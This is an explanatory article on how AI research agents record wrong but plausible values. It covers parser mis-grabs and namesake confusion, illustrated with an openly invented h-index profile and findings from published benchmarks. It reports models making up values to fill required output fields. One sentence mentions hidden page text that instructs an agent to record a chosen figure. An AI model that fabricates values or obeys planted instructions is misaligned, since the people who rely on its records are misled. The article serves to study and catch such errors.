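# Plausible Retrieval Errors in Research Agents: Wrong Fields, Wrong People, and How to Catch Them

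## How a research agent turns web pages into recorded values

A research agent is a program built on a language model that searches the web, opens pages, and records or reports what it finds. People use them to write long reports and for more routine work, such as filling a spreadsheet with the revenue of two hundred companies or the citation figures of everyone on a hiring shortlist.

Two of the errors these agents make are hard to notice because the results look like correct answers. In a parser mis-grab, the agent opens the right page but copies the wrong number from it. In a wrong-entity match, it correctly copies a number from a record that belongs to someone else, usually a namesake (a person or organisation with the same or nearly the same name). An entity is the person, organisation or thing that a question is about. A record is the set of values that a source gives for one entity,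 and each named slot in it, such as "h-index", is a field. Comparing a number with the others in its record can often reveal a mis-grab but not a wrong-entity match, because a namesake's numbers are consistent with one another.

### One request and an invented profile

Suppose someone asks an agent to record a researcher's h-index. The physicist Hirsch proposed this measure in 2005, in *An index to quantify an individual's scientific research output*, to sum up a scientist's output in one number. A researcher's h-index is the largest number h for which h of their papers have at least h citations each. Five papers with 10, 8, 5, 4 and 1 citations give an h-index of 4, because four of them have at least 4 citations each, but fewer than five have at least 5. A researcher's total citations must therefore be at least h squared, and Hirsch found that the total was usually three to five times that.

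Google Scholar, Google's search engine for academic literature, shows the h-index and the i10-index on researchers' profile pages. *Google Scholar Citations Open To All* (Connor, 2011), the post that launched the profiles, defined the i10-index as the number of articles with at least ten citations. Each profile gives both measures twice, once for all citations and once for those from the last five years. Penn Libraries explain that the recent h-index covers all of a researcher's publications but counts only the citations they gained in the past five years. An article from 1998 therefore still counts if people still cite it.

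The profile below is invented, and so is its owner. It follows Google Scholar's layout and lists 96 papers.

| | All | Since 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Citations | 4,812 | 2,950 |
| h-index | 33 | 26 |
| i10-index | 41 | 38 |

The figures are realistic in combination. An h-index of 33 requires at least 1,089 citations, and the total of 4,812 is about 4.4 times that minimum, within Hirsch's usual range. If the requester wants the all-years h-index from Google Scholar, the correct value is 33.

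### From the query to the cell

*Benchmarking and Error Analysis of Deep Search and Deep Research LLM Agents* (Yu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) reduces a research agent's actions to searching, fetching a page, and stopping. Those three actions are enough to describe how the agent operates, but dividing the process into seven steps helps show where a single number goes wrong, because the agent discards information at each step.

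The agent first writes a query. The requester may have supplied a name, a university, a discipline and an email address, but the query may well contain only the name and "h-index". Any details the agent leaves out cannot help distinguish the researcher from others with the same name unless the agent uses them later.

The search engine returns a ranked list of entries, each with a title, a web address and a snippet of text. The agent chooses one entry and drops the others. If it drops a second profile under the same name, it loses useful evidence. Some agents rely on the snippets and never open the pages behind them, an error type that Yu and colleagues call "surface-level skimming".

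If the agent does fetch the page, it gets a copy of the page at that moment, as HTML (the code behind a web page) or as text. The copy may lack content that loads only after a click. Gou and colleagues (2025) point out in *Mind2Web 2*, a benchmark of 130 long web-search tasks, that many websites produce information only in response to a user's actions.

Next, software converts the HTML to plain text for the language model. On a screen, the h-index of 33 appears under "All" and 26 appears under "Since 2021". A careless conversion may reduce the table to "All Since 2021 Citations 4812 2950 h-index 33 26 i10-index 41 38", which keeps every number but no longer shows which column each one belongs to.

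The agent then has to decide whose record this is. Often it takes no separate step to do so, and infers the person's identity because the name at the top of the page matches the name in the request. An agent that relies on the name alone ignores the affiliation, the co-authors and the list of papers, any of which might have shown that the record belongs to someone else.

In the sixth step, the agent picks one of the six numbers as the value and drops the other five, along with the column heading that showed what the chosen number meant.

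Last, the agent writes "33" into a cell. It loses the page's address, the date, the heading and any doubt about the person's identity unless the spreadsheet has fields for them. A cell that holds only the number has no provenance, which is the stored record linking a value to the page, passage and time it came from.

This whole sequence can happen without an error message. Yu and colleagues distinguish system-level errors, such as a malformed command, a dead link or a page that blocks automated visitors, from task-level errors, which happen even though the system has worked. Simple rules can find many of the system-level errors in an agent's log. But when an agent writes 26 instead of 33, the log contains no error and the number is well formed. Engineers call a fault a silent failure when it returns wrong but well-formed content without a warning.

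### What the number in the cell claims

The number 33 is shorthand for the claim that this researcher (entity) had an all-years h-index (field) of 33 (value) according to Google Scholar (source) on 7 October 2026 (date). Any one of these five parts can be wrong even when the other four are correct.

| Part | What the agent did | What it recorded |
|---|---|---|
| Entity | Read a namesake's profile | The namesake's h-index, say 19 |
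| Field | Read the "Since 2021" column | 26, as the all-years h-index |
| Value | Dropped a digit | 3 |
| Source | Read Scopus, another citation database | The Scopus figure, as Google Scholar's |
| Date | Read a copy saved in 2024 | The 2024 figure, as today's |

Only the dropped digit produces a number that isn't a real h-index. In the other four rows, the agent has recorded a real h-index of some kind, which is a large part of why the value looks right. The 26, for example, is an ordinary h-index for a mid-career scientist, but it isn't the one the agent was asked to find.

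The entity matters more than the other parts, and Gou and colleagues score agents accordingly. If a task asks for a particular paper and then for its first author's email address, and the agent finds the wrong paper, the scoring program does not check the address. Similarly, reading the h-index column carefully does not help if the agent has the wrong person.

Gou and colleagues also score separately whether an answer meets the task's requirements and whether the cited pages support each statement. If an agent reports the h-index of someone else with the same name, the cited page can support the number even though the answer doesn't meet the task's requirements.

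### Correct according to which source, and when

To tell whether a recorded value is wrong, one must compare it with ground truth, a correct value that someone has established independently of the agent. An h-index has an exact definition and a computer does the counting, but the result depends on which papers and citations a database holds, and the three most widely used databases hold different ones. Scopus and Web of Science are subscription databases that index selected publications. Google Scholar gathers anything on the web that appears scholarly, including theses and reports. In *Scientometric analysis of research productivity in clinical pharmacy and practice*, Zoukh, Tabet and Awaisu (2025) counted the articles of 31 pharmacy academics at Qatar University and found 1,266 in Web of Science, 1,270 in Scopus and 1,737 in Google Scholar, even though two of the academics had no Google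 Scholar profile.

The h-index also varies between databases, though less than the paper count does. Khurana and Sharma (2021), in *Impact of h-index on authors ranking*, matched 350 researchers at Monash University in Australia across Scopus and Web of Science, using identifiers to avoid confusing people with the same name. In May 2020 the two databases gave the same h-index for 31% of them. The figures differed by one for 45%, by two for 19%, and by three for 5%.

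The gap to Google Scholar is wider. Minasny, Hartemink and colleagues (2013), in *Citations and the h index of soil researchers and journals*, compared all three databases for 340 soil scientists and found a median h-index of 15 in Google Scholar, 11 in Scopus and 10 in Web of Science. On average, the Google Scholar h-index was 1.4 times the Web of Science one. *The Author-Level Metrics Study* reports medians of 14 in Google Scholar and 12 in Scopus for neurosurgical authors, but many of them had no Google Scholar profile, so the two medians describe different groups of people. *Research productivity of radiation therapy physics faculty in the United States* reports a Google Scholar h-index 1.27 times the Scopus one for 214 medical physicists with data in both systems.

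Dividing the invented profile's h-index of 33 by that last ratio, 1.27, gives 26. An average ratio shouldn't be used to convert one person's h-index, but a Scopus h-index of 26 would be quite believable for this researcher. So if a cell contains 26 and names no source, nobody can tell from the cell whether the agent copied the wrong column of Google Scholar or read Scopus correctly.

Retrieval dates cause the same problem on a smaller scale. Google Scholar updates its figures automatically as it finds new citations, so if a checker opens the profile a month later and sees 34, that doesn't show the recorded value was wrong. The h-index on a live profile can also fall, for instance when the owner removes articles that belong to someone else. Hirsch's observation that a person's h-index cannot fall over time holds as long as the list of papers doesn't change. The recent h-index can fall even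 without an edit, because its five-year window moves.

A researcher's h-index therefore has a correct value only for a given source and date. If the user specifies neither, the agent has to choose both and should record its choices.

### Errors of other kinds

A wrong number can also reach the cell by routes that involve neither a mis-grab nor a namesake.

The agent may make the number up. In *Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?*, Zhan, Fan and colleagues (2026) call a claim a fabrication when nothing the agent retrieved supports it, and a misattribution when the cited document does not support it, though another retrieved document may. They tested six research agents on 100 queries. Fabrications accounted for 10% to 15% of claims and misattributions for 7% to 21%, depending on the agent. Those rates do not carry over to everyday use, because the team chose queries that tend to cause agents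 to make errors. The rates also do not measure wrong-entity matches. If an agent copies 19 from a namesake's profile and cites that profile, the source contains both the name and the number, so a check of the claim against its source is likely to let it through. Zhan and colleagues separately count later actions that build on an earlier hallucination. A wrong h-index can spread in much the same way, for instance if the agent then ranks a shortlist by it.

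The page itself may be wrong or out of date. A university biography written in 2022 may still give the h-index from that year. Published tables can also contain errors. In one web version of the article by Minasny and colleagues, a table gives the soil scientists' Google Scholar h-indices a lower quartile of 26, a median of 15 and an upper quartile of 26. A lower quartile cannot exceed the median, so the first 26 must be wrong. The error may have been in the original table or introduced when it was converted for the web. An agent that records 26 as the lower quartile has read the page correctly but recorded a wrong value.

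Finally, someone may plant false content on purpose, such as a padded biography or hidden text that instructs the agent to record a certain figure. Mis-grabs and namesake errors can happen without an adversary, but planted content is a security problem because the person behind it can adapt to the agent's checks.

The merged profile is the most common borderline case. Google Scholar tells authors that the statistical model it uses to distinguish people with similar names is not always accurate. Subscription databases also merge profiles. Zoukh and colleagues found that one academic's Web of Science profile included work by researchers with similar names, and they had to remove 136 papers by hand; Scopus and Google Scholar did not have the error. Harzing (2018), in *Google Scholar Profiles*, describes merging on a larger scale. The ten most cited authors in Web of Knowledge (the platform that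 hosted Web of Science) all had the surname Zhang, Wang, Li or Liu, and published on average twelve articles a day.

A merged profile is partly about the right person, but it also includes a namesake's papers. It is in effect a group, and Hirsch noted that a group's h-index will generally be higher than any member's and lower than the sum. If the invented researcher's profile absorbed a namesake with an h-index of 19, the page would show an h-index between 33 and 52. It makes sense to class this as a false page, because the mistake happened before the agent read the page, but it can be noticed in the same way as a wrong-entity match, by checking whether the papers plausibly come from one person. Hirsch met this problem in his own data on Nobel laureates and kept only the 76% whose names were unique in the citation index.

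The other borderline case is the stale snippet. Suppose the live profile shows an h-index of 33, the search engine's stored snippet still shows 31, and the agent records 31 without opening the page. This is closer to an outdated page than to a mis-grab, because the agent picked the right person and field, and the snippet contained no other h-index to confuse it with. The value would be correct if recorded with the snippet's date instead of today's, but search results often don't include a date.

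## Parser mis-grabs: the right page but the wrong number

Parsing a page means picking the wanted pieces out of its code or text. In a research agent, a fixed rule, conversion software or a language model may do this, and a value often passes through all three before it reaches the cell. Any of the three can cause a mis-grab.

The table below lists wrong values that six mechanisms could produce from the invented profile, whose all-years h-index is 33. The cases are hypothetical, but each follows from how such tools work.

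| Mechanism | What happens | Recorded h-index |
|---|---|---|
| A rule selects by position | Google rewords a heading, or adds a number above the table | 26 or 2,950 |
| A rule takes the first number after a label | The label reads "h-index since 2021", or all the labels come before all the numbers | 2021 or 4,812 |
| Software flattens the table | The h-index cells go missing, and the next row's number follows the label | 41 |
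| Neighbouring items run together | The label "h-index" joins the end of the i10-index row | 38 |
| A smaller model summarises the page | The summary gives the recent h-index and omits "since 2021" | 26 |
| The output form requires a number | The metrics never load, and the agent uses the article count | 96 |

Someone with 96 papers can't have an h-index of 4,812 or 2021 and is very unlikely to have one of 96, but 26, 38 and 41 are all plausible.

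### Rules that go by position or label

A program that extracts the same field from many similar pages usually follows a wrapper, a set of rules for locating each value. Running a language model on every page costs more, so some newer systems use a model once to write the wrapper, which they then reuse (Yang, Kim and colleagues, *LiveWeb-IE*, 2026).

Suppose the rule is to take the fourth number in the metrics table. The numbers on the invented profile run 2021, 4,812, 2,950, 33, 26, 41 and 38, so the rule returns 33. This is correct only because the year in the heading "Since 2021" counts as the first number. If Google changes that heading to "Last five years", the rule returns 26 without raising an error. If Google instead puts the article count, 96, at the top of the table, the rule returns 2,950, again without an error.

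Yang and colleagues tested methods that generate wrappers on saved copies of websites and on later versions of the same sites with a changed structure. The F1 score, which combines the share of extracted values that are right with the share of right values that the method extracted, was on average more than 15% lower on the later versions. Some of that drop may come from values that the methods missed entirely, and a blank is much easier to notice than a wrong number.

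Searching for a label avoids relying on position. The usual pattern finds "h-index" and takes the next number, which gives 33 if the text reads "h-index 33 26". But if a page says "h-index since 2021: 26", the next number is 2021. And if the converter reads the table column by column, the text becomes "Citations h-index i10-index All 4812 33 41 Since 2021 2950 26 38", where the next number after "h-index" is the 10 in "i10-index". Restricting the pattern to numbers that stand alone gives 4,812 instead.

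### Tables that lose their headings

An agent could keep headings and cells together by giving the model the page's HTML, which marks every row and column. However, *PIXELRAG* (2026) reports that a system that searched and read raw HTML did worse than one using plain text on nearly every benchmark, because the tags overwhelmed the model. Text-based systems therefore convert pages first and lose some of the structure.

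Hua, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Tessera*, measured this loss on English Wikipedia. For several thousand questions, they had a language model quote the fragments of the source page that supported each answer, then looked for those fragments at every later stage of a typical system. Conversion lost 1% of the quoted paragraph fragments but 16% of the quoted table cells. Of the cells that survived word for word, 31% ended up in a block of text without the table's column headings, because the system cuts long pages into fixed-size blocks.

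In one of their examples, a clear mis-grab, the question was who produced the film *Willy Wonka & the Chocolate Factory*. Wikipedia's summary box names two producers in a list, but the converter dropped the list. The converted text had Mel Stuart next to "Directed by" and nothing next to "Produced by", and a small model, Qwen3.5-4B, answered "Mel Stuart". A stronger model might have detected the missing names. On the invented profile, the same fault would delete 33 and 26 and leave 41 as the next value after "h-index".

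A parser can also keep a table's headings but attach them to the wrong cells. In many web tables, a heading such as "Term of office" spans two columns, one for the year a governor took office and one for the year they left. A program that pairs headings with cells in the order they appear in the code will be off by one column from the second of these columns onward. In an illustration by Hua and colleagues, this method labels 2010, the year a governor left office, as the governor's party. When they tried it on 2.9 million table rows, it attached a wrong heading or dropped one in 32.5% of them.

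That rate describes one crude method, not how often answers are wrong. A language model can often work out that 2010 isn't a political party, but it has no such clue when the values are 33 and 26. The invented profile has an empty top-left cell. Software that skips this cell will pair "All" with the label "h-index" and "Since 2021" with 33, leaving 26 without a heading. An agent that needs the all-years figure might then reject 33 because it is paired with "Since 2021" and record 26 instead.

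Hua and colleagues' converter copies each merged cell into every position it covers before reading the rows. Their full method raised accuracy by 5 to 6 percentage points on three sets of questions, though part of that gain probably comes from its better choice of passages.

### Items that run together: the ORCID case

In *Conversion problems in AI web search*, Nils Durner describes a 2026 test in which a search tool combined two entries from his profile on ORCID, a service where researchers list their publications and other work. The profile includes a paper on bootstrapping peer-to-peer networks (how a computer joins a network that has no central server) and a withdrawn patent application on signing documents, both from 2008.

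Durner asked "Who is Nils Durner?" in MyChatty, a chat program he develops. The language model Kimi K3 wrongly answered that he held a patent related to bootstrapping peer-to-peer networks.

MyChatty had used the web search tool of OpenRouter, a service that connects programs to many models. Durner replayed the request and found that the tool had passed on a short excerpt instead of the full profile. The excerpt had the paper's title as its heading, followed by the patent application's number, a symposium, a publication date, and the European Patent Office with the status "withdrawn". It also contained details from a third entry.

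From this text, Kimi K3 wrote that Durner had patents on network bootstrapping and on mobile document signing. A DeepSeek model described his peer-to-peer research as "including patents" and gave the application's number as an example. OpenAI's Luna did not use the ORCID excerpt and made no claim about patents.

Durner argues that the models were putting damaged evidence into grammatical sentences, not hallucinating. That explains why they linked the patent to the wrong subject, but not why they ignored the word "withdrawn", which was in the excerpt.

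He then tried other ways of reading the same page:

- Exa, a search service, returned the full text with the entries separate, and Kimi K3 kept the paper and the application apart. Exa's shorter highlights put fragments of both next to each other, but neither Kimi K3 nor DeepSeek made the false claim from them.
- Jina Reader, which converts web pages to text, also kept the entries separate, and so did both models. DeepSeek still called the withdrawn application a patent and concluded that Durner held several.
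- MyChatty's built-in browser had a related fault. Its converter separated awards from their dates, and DeepSeek gave a 2025 award from OpenAI the 2024 date of a different award. Durner replaced the converter with one based on a tool called Turndown, which kept each organisation, date and award together, and DeepSeek then reported the dates correctly.

Durner tested only one page with a handful of models, so his test doesn't show how often such errors happen. But he could locate the fault unusually well because he could read the excerpt, knew the truth and could change the converter. Every detail in the false claim about the patent came from his own profile, so checking that the agent had found the right Nils Durner would not have revealed the error.

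### Summaries between the page and the agent

OpenRouter's tool had heavily compressed the page before any model in MyChatty saw it. Durner reports that Anthropic's page-fetching tool uses a small model, Haiku, to compress pages, although his own attempts to use it on the ORCID page failed. A summary of the invented profile might read "2,950 citations and an h-index of 26". Both numbers are right for the period since 2021, but if the summary omits the period, the main model cannot recover it.

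*Who is the Agent to Blame?* (Hirsch, Wan and colleagues, 2026) measures how much goes wrong at each such handover. (The first author, Eran Hirsch, is not the physicist who proposed the h-index.) It covers three open-source systems for writing long, cited reports: Nvidia's AI-Q, MS-Agent and TrajectoryKit. In each, one component searches and condenses pages, another writes research notes from the results, and an orchestrator assembles the final report. MS-Agent also has a component that drafts chapters.

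The team ran each system on 20 research questions and sampled up to ten outputs per component for each question. A language model then compared each sampled sentence with the material the component had received. It counted a mistake if the material did not support the sentence or the component had mishandled the citations.

| Output | AI-Q | MS-Agent | TrajectoryKit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Snippets extracted from one page | 3.8% | 6.4% | – |
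| Summaries of one page | – | 0.9% | 14.9% |
| Summaries across several pages | 62.0% | – | – |
| Research notes | 70.8% | 46.6% | 50.0% |
| Chapter drafts | – | 61.6% | – |
| Orchestrator's text | 30.9% | 16.8% | 92.5% |

These counts include citation mistakes, so a true sentence that has lost its link counts as wrong. For AI-Q's orchestrator, 31% of the mistakes were unsupported content, which affected about one in ten sampled sentences. For its research notes, the share was 79%, which affected more than half of all sampled sentences.

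The gap between 3.8% and 62.0% also comes partly from the scoring. Snippets are copied word for word from a known page, so the team checked them only for missing important context. They checked the summaries for unsupported content and citation mistakes.

Even so, a small model does not necessarily garble a page. MS-Agent uses GPT-5 nano, its smallest model, for its one-page summaries, and they have the lowest mistake rate in the table. TrajectoryKit's model, gpt-oss-20b, did the same job much worse. Combining several pages seems riskier than condensing one, but the comparison isn't controlled, because the systems use different models and AI-Q buys its multi-page summaries from a search service.

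Once a mistake is in a summary, later components can pass it on without making a new one. In one case, AI-Q's search summary included a claim, found in none of the retrieved pages, that a new US Space Force office would put its tracking data into shared databases. The research notes repeated the claim with links to real articles, and the final report repeated it again.

The team also gave AI-Q's orchestrator the original snippets instead of the research notes. On 50 questions, the share of claims supported by their citations rose from 64.5% to 69.7%. Each figure has a standard error of about four points, so the improvement is plausible but not firmly established.

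Hirsch and colleagues' study has two limits that matter for a value like the h-index. They examined running text and left out the numbers in tables, and their automatic judge agreed with human annotators on only 76% of the 50 sentences they used to check it.

### Output fields that must have a value

Software that fills a spreadsheet or database usually makes the model answer in JSON, a text format with named fields, and uses a schema to list the required fields. If the page lacks one of the values, the model can either leave the field empty, which breaks the format, or fill it anyway.

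Usman (2026), in *PhantomFill*, tested what models do when the information they are asked for is missing. He gave thirteen models a social media post that showed the number of likes and replies but no text from any reply, and asked how people had reacted. GPT-5.5 declined to describe the reaction in 98% of trials when it could answer in ordinary prose, but made one up in all 40 trials when it had to fill in a required "sentiment" field. Ten of the thirteen models made up a reaction every time the field was required. The other three were Claude models, two of which mostly refused to fill in the form.

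The type of field mattered too. In a second test, GPT-5.5 was given a customer support ticket for a phone call that nobody had transcribed. It chose a mood for the customer from a fixed list in all 20 trials, but it never invented a quotation, because it could write "no quote available" in the text field. An h-index field that accepts only whole numbers doesn't allow a note like that.

Usman's inputs contained nothing relevant to copy, so the models had to invent. A real page usually has other material that the model can copy instead. *Padding to k* (Barali and Paudel, 2026) tested this by asking eight open-weight models (models anyone can download and run) to extract lists of items from 558 documents, using schemas that sometimes set a minimum number of items. One document was an email containing a single request. When the schema required at least three items, Qwen3.5-9B returned the request,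 another sentence from the email, and the sign-off "Thanks, Alan".

In documents with too few items, stating a minimum raised the share of overlong lists from 34.5% to 55.4%. Most of the surplus entries were real text from the document but not the kind of item requested, and close to half of all surplus entries passed a check that the entry appears in the source. Many programs automatically send a reply back to the model if it doesn't fit the schema. For Qwen3.5-9B, one such retry raised the share of overlong lists among the replies sent back from 10% to 69%.

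These experiments used lists of text, and Barali and Paudel did not test records with several fields, so we are only inferring that a required h-index field would have the same effect. An agent could record 96 because the metrics table loads late, the converted text has the article count but no h-index, and the schema requires a whole number.

Barali and Paudel also cite an audit by Qian (2026) of models that extracted names and other items from reports on computer security threats. Qian estimated that 65.6% of the wrongly extracted items were copied correctly but from the wrong context, while only 1.2% had no support in the report.

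### How often agents misread a page

Benchmarks mostly count mis-grabs together with other errors, so their figures give only a rough idea of how common mis-grabs are.

The closest category in *Mind2Web 2* is the "synthesis error", in which the cited page contains the right information but the agent extracts or reports it incorrectly, such as by giving the wrong price for a product. For 30 tasks, annotators looked for such errors in answers from ChatGPT Search, Perplexity Pro Search, Hugging Face Open Deep Research, OpenAI Deep Research and OpenAI's web-browsing agent Operator. Synthesis errors were most pronounced in the two search products, and people who did the same tasks sometimes made them too.

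OpenAI Deep Research gave a bad link or a statement that its source did not support in 23% of the tasks, and each of the other systems did so in at least half. Synthesis errors account for only part of those totals. Some of Operator's bad links came from another kind of copying error, in which it opened the correct page but reported an address that was a few words off. The team collected all the answers between April and June 2025, so the results describe systems that are now well out of date.

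Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *PaperAsk*, report much higher failure rates. They gave the ordinary web versions of GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash the title and address of a scientific paper, and asked for the last sentence of the introduction, the numbers of figures and tables, a figure caption and a table caption. Across 140 papers, the models failed in 72% to 91% of cases, depending on the model.

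A single wrong or missing item made the whole answer a failure, which inflates these rates. The five items weren't equally difficult, but if they had been, and if they were independent, an error rate of about 23% per item would produce a failure rate of 72%. The most common error was to return text from the abstract instead of the last sentence of the introduction. This is a mis-grab in the strict sense, because the text came from the right paper but the wrong section. Wu and colleagues suggest that models do this because abstracts often appear in search snippets. Some of the wrong captions came from other pages, such as blog posts that paraphrased the paper.

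Different versions of a paper also caused errors. GPT-5 reported four tables in the conference version of *Attention Is All You Need* and gave a caption for the fourth, but that version has only three.

The same models did far better under other conditions. When Wu and colleagues built agents that could call search tools up to ten times per question, GPT-5 got all the items right for 88% to 92% of the papers, compared with 39% to 51% for GPT-4o. In a separate task, the models judged whether papers supported given claims. They failed 12% to 18% of the time when given links in the web versions, but only 1% to 3% when given the full text. Much of the problem apparently came from the text the models received rather than their ability to read it.

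Most newer measurements of single-field extraction use documents. *ExtractBench* (2026) had six models fill in long schemas from 35 documents, including research papers, résumés and credit agreements. Only 51% of the outputs were valid JSON, and within those, 65% to 80% of the fields were correct. However, the errors include omissions as well as wrong values, and long documents with hundreds of fields are harder than a profile page with six numbers.

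*Real-Time Trustworthiness Scoring for LLM Structured Outputs and Data Extraction* (2026) tested five models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, and describes recurring errors. One was mixing up values of the same type, such as different dates in the same document. Google Scholar's two h-indices present the same problem.

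## Wrong-entity matches: a true record of a different person

The invented researcher's h-index is 33, but an agent that opens the profile of someone with the same name may accurately record that person's h-index, 19. To avoid this error, the agent has to infer from clues such as a university or a co-author's name whether the profile belongs to the person in the request.

Statisticians met the same problem when combining files about the same people, such as birth and marriage records, that shared no identification number. Ivan Fellegi and Alan Sunter of Canada's Dominion Bureau of Statistics gave it a general mathematical treatment in *A Theory for Record Linkage* (1969).

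### What each clue is worth

Their method needs two numbers for every clue. The number m is the chance that the clue agrees when two records belong to the same person, and u is the chance that it agrees when they belong to different people. An agreeing clue multiplies the odds of a match by m/u. A disagreeing clue multiplies them by (1 − m)/(1 − u), which is normally less than 1. (Odds of 1 to 4 are the same as a probability of 1 in 5, or 0.2.)

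The values below are invented, but they are reasonable for a request that gives a researcher's university, field and one co-author.

| Clue | m | u | Factor if it agrees | Factor if it disagrees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Institution | 0.7 | 0.005 | 140 | 0.30 |
| Research field | 0.9 | 0.05 | 18 | 0.11 |
| Named co-author | 0.5 | 0.0005 | 1,000 | 0.50 |

The institution's m is well below 1 because researchers move and profiles go out of date. A matching co-author is the strongest clue, since very few namesakes will have written a paper with that person. But if the co-author doesn't appear, the odds only halve, because the right person's profile would lack the name half the time. A different research field cuts the odds to about a tenth of what they were.

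Consistency within the record is worth nothing as a clue. Its factor is about 1, because a namesake's figures fit together just as well.

Fellegi and Sunter added the logarithms of the factors, which is equivalent to multiplying them. They then sorted pairs of records into matches, non-matches and an in-between group for a clerk to review. An agent should set the boundaries between these groups according to how much harm a wrong value would do.

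### 400 researchers with one name

The calculation also needs starting odds. Suppose 400 researchers share the name, each has a profile, and the agent opens one knowing only the name. One of the 400 is the right person, so the odds that the agent has opened the right profile are 1 to 399.

| Clues that agree | Odds of a match | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Name only | 1 to 399 | 0.0025 |
| Name and institution | 0.35 to 1 | 0.26 |
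| Name, institution and field | 6.3 to 1 | 0.86 |
| Name, institution, field and co-author | 6,300 to 1 | above 0.999 |

About two of the 399 namesakes (0.5%) will be at that university by coincidence, and the right person's profile has a 70% chance of listing it. That makes an average of 0.7 correct profiles for every two wrong ones, so a profile with the right name and university has only a 0.26 probability of belonging to the right person.

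If only two researchers have the name, the starting odds are even, and the institution alone raises the probability to 0.99. The profile page can be identical in both cases because it doesn't show how many other people have the name. The agent might get a rough idea of that number from the other search results.

A points system is a rougher way to do the same thing. Zhao and Chen (2024), in *Scholar Name Disambiguation with Search-enhanced LLM Across Language*, built agents that searched the web for scholars, extracted a profile of each, and compared profiles under the same name. A matching institution earned 2 points, each shared period of education or employment earned 3, and similar research keywords earned 1 to 4. Two profiles with at least 7 points counted as the same person. A matching institution and a perfect keyword match add up to only 6 points, so the agent also needs a shared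 period of education or employment.

The comparisons were 98% accurate with GPT-4o and 86.6% accurate with Tencent's Hunyuan model. Neither figure separates false matches from missed ones. The threshold is also the same for every name, although 7 points are much better evidence for a rare name than for one shared by hundreds of people.

### Clues that overlap

Multiplying the factors is correct only if the clues are independent, meaning that among namesakes, having the right university doesn't make the right field or co-author any more likely. Fellegi and Sunter assumed this to keep the calculation manageable, but the assumption is a poor one when matching researchers, because universities specialise and people often write papers with colleagues in their own department.

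Suppose the university in the example is a technical one, where 25% of the namesakes work in the right field instead of 5%, and the named co-author also works there, so a namesake in that field has a 5% chance of having written a paper with them. The factor for the field falls from 18 to 3.6, and the factor for the co-author falls from 1,000 to 10. All three clues still agree, but the odds of a correct match are now about 12.6 to 1, and the chance of a wrong match has risen from about 1 in 6,300 to about 1 in 14.

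Several people at one university often share a name. *The myth of the academic superstar* (Harzing, 2026) summarises Harzing's 2015 research, in which she looked up the full name Yang Wang in a citation database. The database placed "Yang Wang" in nine units at Fudan University alone, including genetics, neurosurgery, urology and macromolecular science. Checking the field would separate most of these people, but it would help much less with two who both worked in surgery.

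Overlapping clues can also make an agent reject the right person. When a researcher moves, both the university and the recent co-authors may change. Multiplying the factors for both disagreements (0.30 and 0.50) then counts the move twice.

The agent should be careful with its own search terms for a similar reason. If it searched for the name together with the university, most of the results will mention the university. That match may count as evidence once, but finding it again on the page adds nothing. The search engine may also return pages about someone with a different name. Zhao and Chen give the example of a search for "Lin Jing, Sun Yat-sen University", which might return pages about a Lin Liang.

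### When the right person has no profile

The example so far assumes that one of the 400 profiles belongs to the right person. If that person has no profile, every candidate is wrong, but an agent that looks for the best match will still pick one.

With the invented values, and no profile for the right person, there's an 86% chance that at least one of the 399 namesakes has the right university, and about a 9.5% chance that at least one has both the right university and the right field. The chance that at least one matches all three clues is about 1 in 20,000 if the clues are independent, but about 1 in 40 with the overlaps described above.

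An agent that only compares candidates with each other can be far too confident in the best one, because it ignores the possibility that all of them are wrong. Suppose it finds two profiles under the name, one with the right field but a different university and the other matching on neither. If one of the two has to be right, the first has a probability of 0.994. But if, before comparing them, there was a 30% chance that the person had no profile and a 35% chance for each of the two, the first drops to 0.86. Nearly all the rest goes to the possibility that both are wrong.

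Missing records are common enough to matter. Zhao and Chen (2025), in *Accuracy Assessment of OpenAlex and Clarivate Scholar ID with an LLM-Assisted Benchmark*, looked for researchers in two databases that give each author an identifier, the free OpenAlex and one from Clarivate, the company behind Web of Science. They found no OpenAlex identifier for 100 of 900 authors in China. They found no Clarivate identifier for 30 of those 900, 14 of 900 authors in the United States, and 8 of 766 in Europe. All the authors in the study had published in leading journals, so a student or an industry researcher may well be harder to find.

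The right person can also be on the web but missing from the search results. In Zhao and Chen's 2024 experiments, agents started with Chinese scholars' names in Latin letters and the English names of their institutions. With GPT-4o, the agents retrieved the scholar's information in 40% to 49% of cases, depending on the search engine. When they first worked out the name in Chinese characters, where they could, and searched with that, the figure rose to between 89% and 96%. Chinese characters can also distinguish names that look identical in Latin letters.

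### Errors already in the databases

An agent that has identified the right person may still open a merged profile. Zhao and Chen (2025) measured how often this happens. They took corresponding authors of papers published in leading journals between 2019 and 2023, used language-model agents to identify each author's papers, and compared the results with the databases.

| Clarivate identifiers | China | United States | Europe |
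|---|---|---|---|
| Authors in the sample | 900 | 900 | 766 |
| Authors with more than one identifier | 147 | 104 | 104 |
| Identifiers shared by several authors | 40 | 5 | 171 |

An author with more than one identifier has a split record. An agent that opens only one part will find the right person but too few papers, and probably too low an h-index. When authors share an identifier, their records are merged, and the agent will find too many papers and probably too high an h-index.

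Zhao and Chen conclude that wrongly combined records are the bigger problem in Clarivate's data, even though split records are more common in the Chinese and American columns. They were counting papers, and a single shared identifier can bring in many papers by other people.

These rates shouldn't be applied to researchers in general, because the sample was chosen to include many names that appeared with more than one email address, which makes it harder than average. The European figure of 171 looks odd, since Zhao and Chen blame duplicated names mainly on the way Chinese names are written in Latin letters. Some of those European cases may be errors in the reference lists, which were produced by agents that can make mistakes.

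They also found other faults in OpenAlex. Of 463 papers they found in both OpenAlex and Clarivate, 162 had a different publication year in each, and a check against Google Scholar favoured Clarivate. One paper appeared on its author's OpenAlex page but was missing when they requested the same author's papers through the API, the interface that programs use. An agent and a person checking its work could therefore see different lists for the same author.

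Google Scholar makes similar errors, some of them easy to recognise. Times Higher Education's *Google Scholar’s citation errors skew h-index leaderboards* (2025) describes a British professor of education who ranked highly in "educational leadership" mainly because of papers on nuclear physics. Google Scholar also credited an Australian education professor with work by the economist Jeffrey Sachs. The magazine attributes most of these errors to common surnames such as Brown, Jones and Smith.

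Not all of these errors involve namesakes. Selahattin Turan topped the same ranking because his profile included more than 80,000 citations of a research guide that he had only translated into Turkish. He corrected the profile after the magazine contacted him. An agent that accurately copied the uncorrected count would still report a number that included citations of someone else's work, but searching for other people called Selahattin Turan wouldn't reveal the cause.

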